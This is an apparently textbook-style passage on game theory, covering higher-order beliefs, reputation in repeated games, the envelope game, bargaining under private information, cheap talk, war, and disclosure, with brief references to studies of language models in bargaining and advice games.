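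Mertens and Zamir collected every chain that meets this condition into a single *universal type space*. Each chain corresponds to one belief about the facts and the other players' chains, so it can serve as a type in Harsanyi's sense. Chains that could have come from a common prior make up only part of the space. A modeller can therefore use types to describe two people who misjudge each other, without assuming they share a common prior.

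However, a game with a type space this large may have no equilibrium. Hellman and Levy describe a two-player game from 2014 that lacks even an approximate equilibrium, and they show that such failures can also occur when the players have a common prior. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song (2025) report that other researchers have used the 2014 example to construct a game that has no Bayesian equilibrium on the universal type space, even though each player has finitely many actions.

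Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria exist in a wide class of games if the players' beliefs are *absolutely continuous*. This means that some benchmark distribution, under which all types are independent, gives positive probability to every event that any player ever considers possible. Beliefs always meet this condition when there are finitely many types and finitely many possible facts.

The condition can also hold when guilt varies continuously. Suppose each player thinks the other's guilt is probably close to her own, but they disagree about how close. Kojevnikov and Song show that such beliefs can't come from a common prior but can still be absolutely continuous. The condition fails if both players are certain that their guilt is *exactly* equal. A player would then be certain of a different value for the other's guilt at each level of her own, and no benchmark can give a positive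 probability to every value on a continuous scale.

### Almost common knowledge

In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein published the *electronic mail game*, which shows how much can depend on higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what the other player believes, and so on. To illustrate it with Hume's meadow, suppose two neighbours each choose whether to turn out or stay at home. Staying at home brings 0. If the meadow is flooded and both turn out, each gets 2, but anyone who turns out alone, or to a dry meadow, gets −3. The meadow floods 40 per cent of the time, and only one neighbour, Ann, can see it from her house.

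If Ann and Ben saw the flood together, turning out would be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that Ann's computer automatically sends Ben a message when the meadow floods. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ann and Ben then each see how many messages their own computer has sent and decide whether to turn out.

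If Ben receives nothing, the meadow is almost certainly dry, so he stays at home. If Ann has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost (a 1 per cent chance) or Ben's reply did (0.99 per cent). So it is slightly more likely than not that Ben received nothing and will stay at home. Even if Ben would turn out after receiving her message, Ann can expect only 2 × 0.4975 − 3 × 0.5025, or about −0.5, from turning out, so she stays at home too.

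If Ben has sent one reply and heard nothing more, his reply is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. If it was, Ann is in the position just described and will stay at home, so Ben stays at home too. The same reasoning applies however many messages they exchange. Even after twenty confirmations, when both know that the meadow is flooded and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, both stay at home.

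The result depends on the loss from turning out alone exceeding the gain from draining the meadow together. If the loss were 1 instead of 3, Ann would do better to turn out after one unanswered message, provided Ben would turn out if he had received it. The confirmations also do harm. If the computers sent only Ann's first message, Ann could turn out whenever she saw a flood, and Ben whenever he heard from her. She would expect a payoff of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95, and he would know that she was coming.

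People whose cooperation depends on mutual assurance may therefore gain little from reassuring each other one more time. They can do better by agreeing in advance that one message is enough, or by meeting. As Aumann points out, an event becomes common knowledge if two people are present when it happens and see each other there. Neighbours who pledge their help together at the meadow don't have to wonder whose message was the last to arrive.

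## How doubt about others' motives can sustain cooperation

A slight doubt about another player's motives can sustain cooperation, even though in the electronic mail game a slight doubt about what a neighbour knows is enough to keep both people at home. If two ordinary players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, and each is sure of the other's motives, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the players may instead cooperate until near the end if there is even a small chance that one of them is someone who returns favours.

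They modelled this person as a player of *tit-for-tat*, who cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before. This strategy had won a prisoner's dilemma tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A tit-for-tat player doesn't calculate, and will return a favour even in the last round, when there is nothing more to gain from it.

### A game of three rounds

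Suppose Claudia and Laura play three rounds with the standard payoffs, choosing at the same time in each. Both know that Claudia is ordinary. Laura plays tit-for-tat with probability *p* and is otherwise ordinary, and only she knows which. If *p* is at least one half, these plans form an equilibrium:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laura, if tit-for-tat** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
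| **Laura, if ordinary** | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Claudia** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

An ordinary Laura gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. If she defected in round 1, she would get 3, but Claudia would know that she isn't a tit-for-tat player. Both would defect in the remaining two rounds, and Laura would end with 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. By hiding her type, she gives up 1 in the first round and gains 2 in the second. Hiding it for longer wouldn't help, because Claudia will defect in round 3 anyway.

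Claudia will certainly defect in round 3, so she has four plans to compare:

| Claudia's first two moves | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against ordinary Laura | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 7 | 3 | 3 + 4*p* |
| cooperate, defect | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2*p* |
| defect, cooperate | 6 | 4 | 4 + 2*p* |
| defect, defect | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When *p* is exactly one half, all four plans bring 5. When *p* is higher, cooperating twice is best. Laura's cooperation in round 1 doesn't show Claudia which type Laura is, because both types cooperate then. Claudia finds out in round 2, when an ordinary Laura cheats her.

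The shortest game in which an ordinary Laura has reason to pretend lasts three rounds. In a two-round game, she would get 2 + 1 = 3 by cooperating first, but 3 + 1 = 4 by defecting at once.

### Why a longer game needs less doubt

A longer game can sustain cooperation even if the chance *p* that Laura plays tit-for-tat is much smaller than one half. Suppose Claudia cooperates until Laura defects and then defects for ever. Compared with mutual defection throughout, Claudia gains 1 in every round if Laura plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 in total if Laura is ordinary. Her expected gain over *n* rounds is therefore at least *pn* − 1. The most she can lose by trying Laura out stays the same however long the game is, while the gain from finding a reciprocator grows with the number of rounds left.

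An ordinary Laura can share in that reward by playing tit-for-tat, which keeps her total within 3 of Claudia's. Revealing her type would gain her at most 2 over mutual defection. If enough rounds remain, she does better by continuing to play tit-for-tat.

Adding a fourth round shows how this works when *p* is too low for the three-round equilibrium. Let *p* be 0.3, and imagine a hundred Lauras, of whom 30 play tit-for-tat and 70 are ordinary. In round 1, 30 of the ordinary ones cooperate and 40 defect. Half of the 60 who cooperate are then tit-for-tat players, so Claudia, seeing Laura cooperate, thinks the chance is one half. The three-round game can start from there. Claudia expects 5.4 over the four rounds if she cooperates in the first and 5.2 if she defects, so she cooperates. (With her doubts at exactly one half, she is indifferent between her plans in the last three rounds. She can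 cooperate just often enough to make an ordinary Laura indifferent in round 1 too.)

The chance required halves with every two additional rounds. In a five-round game, an ordinary Laura will certainly cooperate in the first round if *p* is at least one quarter. In a game of 21 rounds, one chance in a thousand is enough.

The general theorem of Kreps and colleagues shows that, in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on *p* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs, an ordinary Laura is certain to act like a tit-for-tat player while more than 8/*p* + 2 rounds remain. For *p* = 0.01 that means 802 rounds, so a game of 10,000 rounds would be mostly cooperative. Kreps and colleagues point out that their proof uses generous margins. Even if Laura were certain to play tit-for-tat, their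 formula would allow for defection in the last eleven rounds, though Claudia would have reason to defect only in the last one.

Cooperation can survive even if Claudia has no doubt about Laura's motives. Suppose Laura is selfish and Claudia knows it, but Laura isn't sure that Claudia knows. Laura then plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Claudia, and Claudia acts as if deceived because this suits her too. Kreps and colleagues show that one can add further layers of doubt about who knows what. Cooperation survives as long as Laura's selfishness is not common knowledge, even if both of them know it.

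Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory, in a paper also called *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) describes a language model that stopped cooperating altogether in the last of ten rounds, and likens its play to the model that Andreoni and Miller tested.

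### When the doubt is about conscience

Tit-for-tat is an unusual motive, because no set of payoffs for single rounds, added up over the game, would make someone follow it to the end. Conscience is a more familiar motive. Kreps and colleagues found that cooperation can also last until the last few rounds provided that each player thinks there is a small chance the other is conscientious, and takes any defection as proof that she isn't.

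However, with conscientious players, each must be unsure of the other's motives. Suppose both know that Claudia is ordinary, while Laura may be conscientious. Claudia, being selfish, will defect in the last round. A conscientious Laura expects this and defects too, since she feels no guilt about defecting on a defector. Neither then has any future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A tit-for-tat Laura can sustain cooperation because she will cooperate in the last round even with someone who is about to defect.

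Cooperation is also not guaranteed when each player suspects the others may be good, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, as it was when Claudia and Laura played only once.

### Reputations for toughness

The same reasoning answers Selten's chain-store paradox, in which backward induction leads all twenty rivals to enter and leaves the chain with only 40.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share a market. In their equilibrium with Selten's payoffs, a rival with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out if it puts the chance of a strong chain above (½)ⁿ. If that chance is one in a thousand, the first eleven rivals stay out, because even an ordinary chain would fight them to protect its reputation.

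When the twelfth rival enters, an ordinary chain fights it about a quarter of the time and otherwise gives in, which permanently ends its reputation. If the chain fights, the next rival raises its estimate that the chain is strong from one in a thousand to one in 256. The ordinary Lauras made their cooperation believable in the same way in the four-round game, where some of them revealed that they were ordinary. Overall, an ordinary chain can expect 73 instead of 40. Kreps and Wilson prove that play must follow this course, except at a few borderline values of the initial doubt, as long as fighting never makes rivals think the chain *less* likely to be strong.

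Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different odd type, a chain that follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting, without calculating. Rivals suspect that they may be facing such a chain. When every rival has an alternative worth at least three quarters of what it would gain by entering unopposed, the number of entries against a chain that always fights is limited, however many towns there are. It will face at most four entries if the initial suspicion is about one in a thousand, nine if it is one in a million and fourteen if it is one in a billion.

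In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. They suggest that the same may be true of honesty, in which case one drawback of social mobility is that people who keep moving have less reason to build a reputation for honesty.

Reputation can sustain price wars as readily as it sustains promise-keeping, and it can be destructive when both sides have a reputation to protect. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a firm faces the same rival repeatedly, and the rival may also be strong. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even if both are almost certain at the start that they will lose money for a while.

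### Choosing the odd type

These models narrow the range of possible outcomes only if the odd type is fixed in advance. In indefinitely repeated games, the folk theorem allows almost any outcome. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that a theorist who is free to choose the odd type can bring back that whole range, even while keeping the type's probability as small as desired.

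The unfair arrangement described earlier, in which Claudia always cooperates and Laura defects in every third round, illustrates the proof. Suppose each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is a devotee of this pattern, who follows it as long as both have done so and defects for ever once either departs from it. An ordinary Claudia can gain at most 2 by breaking the pattern, compared with mutual defection. If she keeps to it, she gains an average of ⅓ per round against a devotee, but risks losing 1 if Laura is ordinary and breaks it first.

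While more than about 900 rounds remain, the first consideration is too weak to outweigh the second, so Claudia lets Laura exploit her. In a game of 100,000 rounds, two ordinary players would follow this pattern in more than 99 per cent of rounds. By the same argument, a devotee of equal treatment would support equal treatment, and a devotee of the reverse pattern would support Claudia's exploitation of Laura. In the prisoner's dilemma, for every feasible pair of average payoffs that are both above 1, there is some odd type that will support it.

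Doubt about the length of the game allows just as wide a range of outcomes. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge, but so does nearly every other outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone.

Kreps and Wilson had already written in 1982 that a clever choice of the initial doubt might produce any result one wanted, and that nothing in game theory would help to make that choice. They also admitted that they had picked a case in which a single lapse destroys a reputation, which makes the reputation more valuable. But they denied that the effect depended on allowing only two types of player, because Milgrom and Roberts had obtained it with a continuous range of types.

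Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged that someone willing to say which kinds of irrationality are likely can use that judgement to argue for some equilibria and against others. Milgrom and Roberts had proposed a test for this purpose, under which a suspicion counts as robust if the behaviour it leads to doesn't refute it. But the test rules out too little. In the unfair arrangement, ordinary players behave exactly like devotees for almost the whole game, so Claudia would see very little to make her doubt that devotees exist.

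A better defence of tit-for-tat is that people often meet partners who return favours, and seldom meet anyone who insists on being cheated every third time. This claim needs evidence from outside the theory, and Axelrod's tournament can't provide much. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to limits on the available strategies, which had removed universal defection as an equilibrium. In new simulations without this flaw, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it and it died out.

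The 1982 results show that backward induction is a poor guide to long games unless the players' selfishness is common knowledge, which it hardly ever is, but they don't show that players will cooperate instead.

### Favours that show character

In these equilibria, an ordinary player can pass for a good one for most of the game. To know whom to trust before the end, people need a sign that is more common in one type of character than the other.

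A favour that requires a sacrifice may show that the person doing it can be trusted. In a model from *Cooperating to show that you care*, a sender first chooses whether to help a receiver, who then decides whether to trust the sender. In the honest equilibrium, senders who help go on to repay trust, those who don't help would betray it, and receivers trust only the helpers.

A favour doesn't distinguish honest senders from cheats just because it requires a sacrifice. Suppose the sender and receiver each get 2 if trust is repaid and 1 if there is no trust, while betrayal gives the sender 3 and the receiver 0. Winning trust then gains a cheat 2 and an honest sender only 1, so the cheat would sacrifice more to look helpful. For the favour to signal honesty, it must require less sacrifice from an honest sender, as it would if she had a stake in the receiver's welfare and so shared in the benefit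 of her help.

### The sealed envelope

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) studied a different sign of character, which is whether people cooperate without first asking how much they would have to give up. People warm to a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are more wary of one who first asks how long it is. The *envelope game* explains why these reactions might be reasonable, even if both colleagues end up reading the paper.

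Suppose Laura has promised to help at Claudia's market stall every week. Each week another employer leaves Laura a sealed envelope containing an offer of work for the same day. She chooses whether to open it, then either helps Claudia or takes the job. Claudia sees both choices and decides whether to keep the arrangement. If Claudia keeps it, the stall has an 80 per cent chance of opening for another week.

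| | Laura gets | Claudia gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Laura helps at the stall** | 1 | 1 |
| **Laura takes a badly paid job (nine weeks in ten)** | 2 | −10 |
| **Laura takes a well-paid job (one week in ten)** | 15 | −10 |

If Laura always helps and Claudia always keeps her on, the arrangement lasts five weeks on average and is worth 5 to Laura. If Claudia cares only whether Laura turns up, Laura will open every envelope and stay loyal until one contains an offer of 15, which is more than the arrangement is worth to her. Claudia would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per week with such a helper, so she is better off without one.

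Suppose instead that Claudia ends the arrangement as soon as Laura opens an envelope, whatever Laura does next. Once Laura has looked, she has lost Claudia and might as well take the job. Looking and then taking the job is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.3 on average, less than the 5 she can expect by never looking. So she leaves the envelopes closed and turns up every week.

In general, let *a* be Laura's payoff from cooperating and *w* the chance of another round. The temptation is low, *c*ₗ, with probability *r*, and high, *c*ₕ, otherwise. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, with a partner who leaves if she looks, when

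*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *rc*ₗ + (1 − *r*)*c*ₕ.

Cooperating after looking is an equilibrium, with a partner who leaves only if she defects, when

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.

The left-hand side is the value of the relationship. Someone who never looks is reliable if this value exceeds the *average* temptation, while someone who looks is reliable only if it exceeds the *largest*. Refusing to look therefore matters most when the value lies between the two, as it does for Laura (5 is between 3.3 and 15). If the best job paid only 4, she could openly look at every offer and Claudia could still rely on her.

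Laura's defection must also harm Claudia enough that *rb* + (1 − *r*)*d* is below zero, where *b* is Claudia's payoff when Laura cooperates and *d* is her payoff when Laura defects. If Claudia lost 5 instead of 10 when Laura stayed away, a helper who stayed away only for the best offers would still be worth having, and Claudia would have little reason to care whether Laura looked in the envelopes. Even when all these conditions hold, there is always a second equilibrium in which Laura would take any job and Claudia ends the arrangement at once.

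Hoffman and colleagues show that Claudia's threat to dismiss Laura for looking, even if Laura then turns up, can pass Selten's test of subgame perfection. For instance, both may treat a look as the start of the bad equilibrium. Claudia then expects Laura to take the next job, so ending the arrangement is her best choice.

People seldom work any of this out, so Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread by learning or evolution. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of fifty values of *a*. The populations settled into three patterns: general defection, cooperation without looking, and a mixture of cooperators who look and cooperators who don't. Each pattern was stable under the same conditions as the corresponding equilibrium. A feeling that it is wrong to check what cooperating would require could therefore spread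 among people who have never thought about the feeling's advantages.

The result depends on Laura being unable to look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues think this is realistic because people who weigh costs tend to hesitate or ask questions. They compare their account with the economist Robert Frank's argument that emotions such as love visibly commit people to their partners. Critics replied that someone in love today might still leave tomorrow. The envelope game requires only that lovers are not checking for better offers and that checking is hard to conceal, so it applies even if love doesn't bind them to stay.

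Hoffman and colleagues connect this to Kant's view that an action's moral worth lies in the principle behind it, not in its results. On their account, people care about motives because motives show how someone will behave when the temptation is larger. This explains the concern without showing that Kant was right, and it makes motives matter because they are useful to other people, a reason Kant would have rejected.

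Not looking also prevents deals that could leave both players better off. When the envelope contains 15, Laura could take the job, pay Claudia 11 to make up for everything she loses, and still have 4 left instead of 1, but she can't propose this without having looked. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point about taboos on weighing "sacred" values such as life against money. People who refuse even to consider such trade-offs gain a reputation for being trustworthy, while the policies they support leave the rest of society worse off.

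## Private information, honesty and the limits of agreement

Two people who consider every offer and talk freely can still miss deals that would benefit both, because each may gain by hiding how much an agreement is worth to them.

### Haggling over a boat

Claudia owns a boat that Laura would like to buy. Each knows what the boat is worth to her, but thinks its value to the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They use a *double auction*, in which Claudia writes down an asking price and Laura writes down a bid, without seeing each other's figures. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, Laura buys the boat for the average of the two. Otherwise Claudia keeps it. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

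If both women wrote down their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through. But if Claudia values the boat at 0.4 and expects Laura to bid honestly, she does best to ask 0.6. She loses some sales that way, but gets a better price in the rest. Laura has the same reason to bid low. In the simplest equilibrium, their figures rise in a straight line with their values:

- Claudia asks two thirds of her value plus ¼;
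- Laura bids two thirds of her value plus 1/12.

The bid reaches the asking price only if Laura's value exceeds Claudia's by at least ¼. If Claudia's value is 0.4 and Laura's is 0.6, Claudia asks about 0.52 and Laura bids about 0.48, so there is no sale, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail in this way. These are the least valuable ones, so the equilibrium still yields about 84 per cent of the possible gain (9/64 out of 1/6, averaged over all pairs of values). The double auction also has many other equilibria, some much less efficient. But *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports that people in eight experiments captured much of the gain and bid roughly as the straight-line equilibrium predicts.

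Laura would lose money by bidding honestly here. If she values the boat at 0.6 and bids 0.6 instead of 0.48, she will buy it 50% more often, but she will pay more for it, and her average gain will fall by a quarter.

### Why no other procedure does better

To show that no bargaining procedure could prevent the lost sales, theorists need a way to consider every possible procedure at once.

A mediator could ask each woman privately for her value and promise to write down the figure that woman would have chosen in the double auction. Neither woman can gain by lying, because a lie would only replace her best figure with another one. Both therefore tell the truth, and the result is the same as before. Since a mediator could do this for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, theorists need only study procedures that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that each person does best by reporting the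 truth if the others do. This is the *revelation principle*. However, this mediator gets truthful answers only by letting every sale worth less than ¼ fail.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the principle to prove that no procedure can make the boat change hands exactly when Laura values it more, given these assumptions:

- each trader knows her own value, which is independent of the other's;
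- each value can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap;
- the traders are risk neutral, so they care only about their average gain;
- either can refuse to take part if she expects to lose by it;
- nobody else puts in money.

One could make honesty safe by charging Laura what the boat is worth to Claudia and paying Claudia what it is worth to Laura. Neither woman could then improve her price by lying, because her report wouldn't affect it. But if the boat is worth 0.4 to Claudia and 0.6 to Laura, Laura would pay 0.4 and Claudia would receive 0.6, so someone else would have to supply the missing 0.2. The shortfall always equals the entire gain from the sale, which averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller average subsidy can make honesty safe and also ensure a sale whenever Laura values the boat more than Claudia does. They also show that, with values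 distributed as they are here, the straight-line equilibrium gives the traders the highest average total gain they can reach without a subsidy.

The theorem fails if the ranges don't overlap. If Claudia's value is always below 0.4 and Laura's always above 0.6, they can trade at 0.5. It can also fail if only a few values are possible. For example, if the boat is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

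A fixed price also has the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting, since each trader only says yes or no. With the original values, a price of 0.5 captures 75 per cent of the possible gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's. A profit-maximizing broker who controlled the trade would do worse for the traders, completing only sales in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ½ and so producing half of the possible gain.

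Traders who can keep talking may reveal their values by waiting, since someone with little to gain from a trade loses less by holding out. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* presents a model in which traders reveal this information gradually, and more quickly when delay hurts them more. As a result, they trade late rather than missing the sale.

All these losses depend on what the traders care about. If Claudia and Laura each cared as much about the other's gain as about her own, the price wouldn't matter to them, and both could safely write down the truth.

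### Advice from someone with a stake

A builder inspects a roof and tells the owner how much of it is damaged. The owner, who thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, wants to replace exactly the damaged part. The builder wants to replace an extra 1/20 of the roof. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the share replaced and the share they wanted. The builder's report is *cheap talk*, a message that is free to send and that the listener can't check.

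If the owner believed every figure, the builder would add 0.05 to it. The owner would then subtract 0.05, which would give the builder reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the builder can in equilibrium reveal only which of several ranges contains the true figure. With a bias of 1/20, the most informative equilibrium has three messages:

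| The builder reports | Damaged share | The owner replaces |
|---|---|---|
| slight damage | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| moderate damage | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| heavy damage | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

At the first cut-off, the damaged share is about 0.133, so the builder would like to replace 0.183. That is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so the builder is indifferent between reporting slight and moderate damage. The same holds at every cut-off only if each range is longer than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. A fourth range won't fit, because the last three would need lengths of more than 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. If the bias is ¼ or more, even two ranges won't fit, and the owner learns nothing. At any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the owner ignores the builder's report.

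Vagueness hurts both of them. On average the owner loses about 0.016 and the builder about 0.018. If the builder always gave the exact figure and the owner believed it, the owner would lose nothing and the builder only 0.0025. Before climbing the ladder, the builder would therefore prefer to be unable to lie. Laura would similarly have gained from being able to promise sincerely in the Foole's game.

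People in experiments often reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, though not necessarily the whole truth, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Truthful AI Advisors*. The language models they tested mostly added their bias to the true figure, an exaggeration that a listener could undo. A very small amount of guilt could sustain complete honesty. Lying to a trusting owner gains the builder at most 0.0025, so if every lie, however small, brings a fixed amount of guilt that outweighs this gain, telling the exact truth is an equilibrium. Guilt that starts at zero and grows with the square of the exaggeration would not be enough, because the builder would still exaggerate slightly.

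### Wars that both sides would rather avoid

Talk achieves even less when the speaker always wants the same response. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they could have shared. In his example, two sides can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Such divisions always exist if the leaders don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are fighting over finely enough.

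Private information can stop the two sides from reaching a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose the first side must make a final demand without knowing whether fighting would cost the second side $5 or $40, which are equally likely. A demand for $55 is safe, because the second side expects no more than $45 from war. If the first side demands $90, the second will give in only if its costs are $40. The first side gets $90 half the time and a war worth $30 the other half, for an average of $60. Since this is more than $55, it demands $90 and accepts a 50% chance of a war that an equal split would have avoided. Powell (2006) describes such choices as a trade-off between risk and return.

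If the first side asked its opponent how much a war would cost, the opponent would always answer "$5", because it wants the smallest possible demand whatever the truth is. The builder and the owner at least agreed that a sound roof needs little work. Fearon proves that, in his model, free announcements don't change the demand or the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random.

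He finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was true. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was hiding how firmly he supported Austria, so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

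A government can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops or staking its reputation, since a bluffer would be less willing to do either. But these steps are convincing partly because they make war more likely.

Fearon accepts Harsanyi's argument for a common prior, so he holds that rational leaders can disagree about who would win a war only if they have different information. He admits that the historical record fits this poorly. If private information were the main cause of such disagreements, leaders should sometimes conclude from an enemy's firmness that the enemy is stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case. Ordinary errors of judgement may therefore explain more of these disagreements than military secrets do. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out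 is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Evidence that others can check

Communication works differently if people can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, a line of work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981.

Suppose boats are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to any buyer, and each value is equally common. Every owner has a surveyor's report, and buyers pay what they expect a boat to be worth. If nobody showed a report, every boat would sell for 3, so the owners of boats worth 4 or 5 will show theirs. The remaining boats are worth 2 on average, so the owners of boats worth 3 will show their reports too. Then the owners of boats worth 2 do the same. Buyers can now infer from an owner's silence that the boat is worth 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

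Unravelling happens only if buyers know that the report exists and draw the right conclusion when they don't see it. Showing the report must also be free or nearly free. If only half the owners have a report, and buyers can't tell which half, they can no longer conclude that an owner who shows no report is hiding a bad one. Owners with a report hide it if their boat is worth 1 or 2, and every boat without a visible report sells for about 2.57.

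People may also commission extra tests in secret and show only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that this can harm the person doing it. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests someone could have run, that person may not be able to persuade them as well as someone who could commit to reporting everything.

Someone with nothing shameful to hide can still have reason not to prove what they know. If Laura proved that the boat was worth 0.9 to her, Claudia could charge her almost 0.9. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which one side can take the whole gain if it knows all of the other's private information. In some equilibria, people with evidence end up worse off than if they could prove nothing.

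DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a strong country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its rival would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but won't risk guessing because attacking the wrong place would be too damaging. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and may have to fight.

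### Disclosure with conditions attached

The country could safely admit inspectors if its rival had already bound itself not to exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton model such commitments by having each player choose a computer program that can examine the others' programs before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The program discloses its private information to programs that will disclose theirs and carry out the agreed plan. If a program won't do both, the others punish it and withhold their information from it.

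Two programs that each simulate the other before acting could run for ever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise cooperates only if its simulation shows the other cooperating. A shared random signal makes the unconditional moves coincide. Unconditional cooperation leaves each program slightly open to exploitation, but the rarer it is, the less anyone can gain from it.

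With commitments of this kind, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them, whatever they privately know, at least what they could expect if the others punished them. That includes outcomes Myerson and Satterthwaite had ruled out. Claudia and Laura could disclose their values of 0.4 and 0.6 and trade at 0.5, because neither would have to be paid to be truthful about a value the other could verify. But the result is another folk theorem, and it covers lopsided agreements as well as fair ones.

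The requirements are severe. Each player must be able to confirm that the program it reads governs the other's behaviour, and to show its own program without revealing its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that artificial agents might send copies of themselves into a sealed environment, which would erase its contents if a copy tried to take out information the other side had refused to disclose. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. Separately developed agents might also be unable to understand one another's commitments.

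### Withholding and lying

All these models describe what people gain by being less than open, but not when it is wrong. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a five-point scale to grade the honesty of language models that bargain. Outright lies score 0, misleading but technically true statements score 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2. A bargainer scores 3 for being open while still pursuing its own interest, and 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest.

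Most people would probably rank these in the same order, but equilibrium theory gives no basis for the ranking, because it treats a message as meaning whatever the listener can infer from it. When Laura bids 0.48 for a boat she values at 0.6, she isn't lying, since a bid is not a statement of value and Claudia knows that buyers bid low. If Laura says that she can't go above 0.48, she is lying. Yet if every buyer said this, sellers would allow for it just as they allow for low bids, and it would deceive nobody.

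The difference between lying and staying silent matters when the listener believes what they are told. A successful lie gives them a false belief, whereas silence usually leaves them uncertain, and they can protect themselves if they know that something may be missing. A buyer who has never heard of surveyors' reports can't do this, so hiding a bad report from them has much the same effect as lying about it and seems little more excusable.

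Players can also serve their own interests by choosing which truths to disclose. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each path by its worst possible outcome. The other player truthfully commits to a move that removes the danger from one path. The cautious player then takes that path, to the other player's benefit.

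Withholding information can harm third parties even when buyers are fully alert. In the market where half the owners have reports, buyers pay 2.57 for boats worth 2.57 on average, so they lose nothing overall. But the owners who hide bad reports gain at the expense of those who have no report, whose boats are worth 3 on average and sell for 2.57.

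## Moral theories built on these games

Game theory can predict which owners will hide a bad surveyor's report, but it can't establish whether they are entitled to. Several theorists have still tried to build moral theories from games. In *Decision Theory*, Eggleston (2017) distinguishes arguments for moral principles based on what people would choose in an imaginary situation, such as Harsanyi's, from attempts to derive morality from rationality, such as David Gauthier's. Ken Binmore and the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull drew on evolution instead.

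### An equal chance of being anyone

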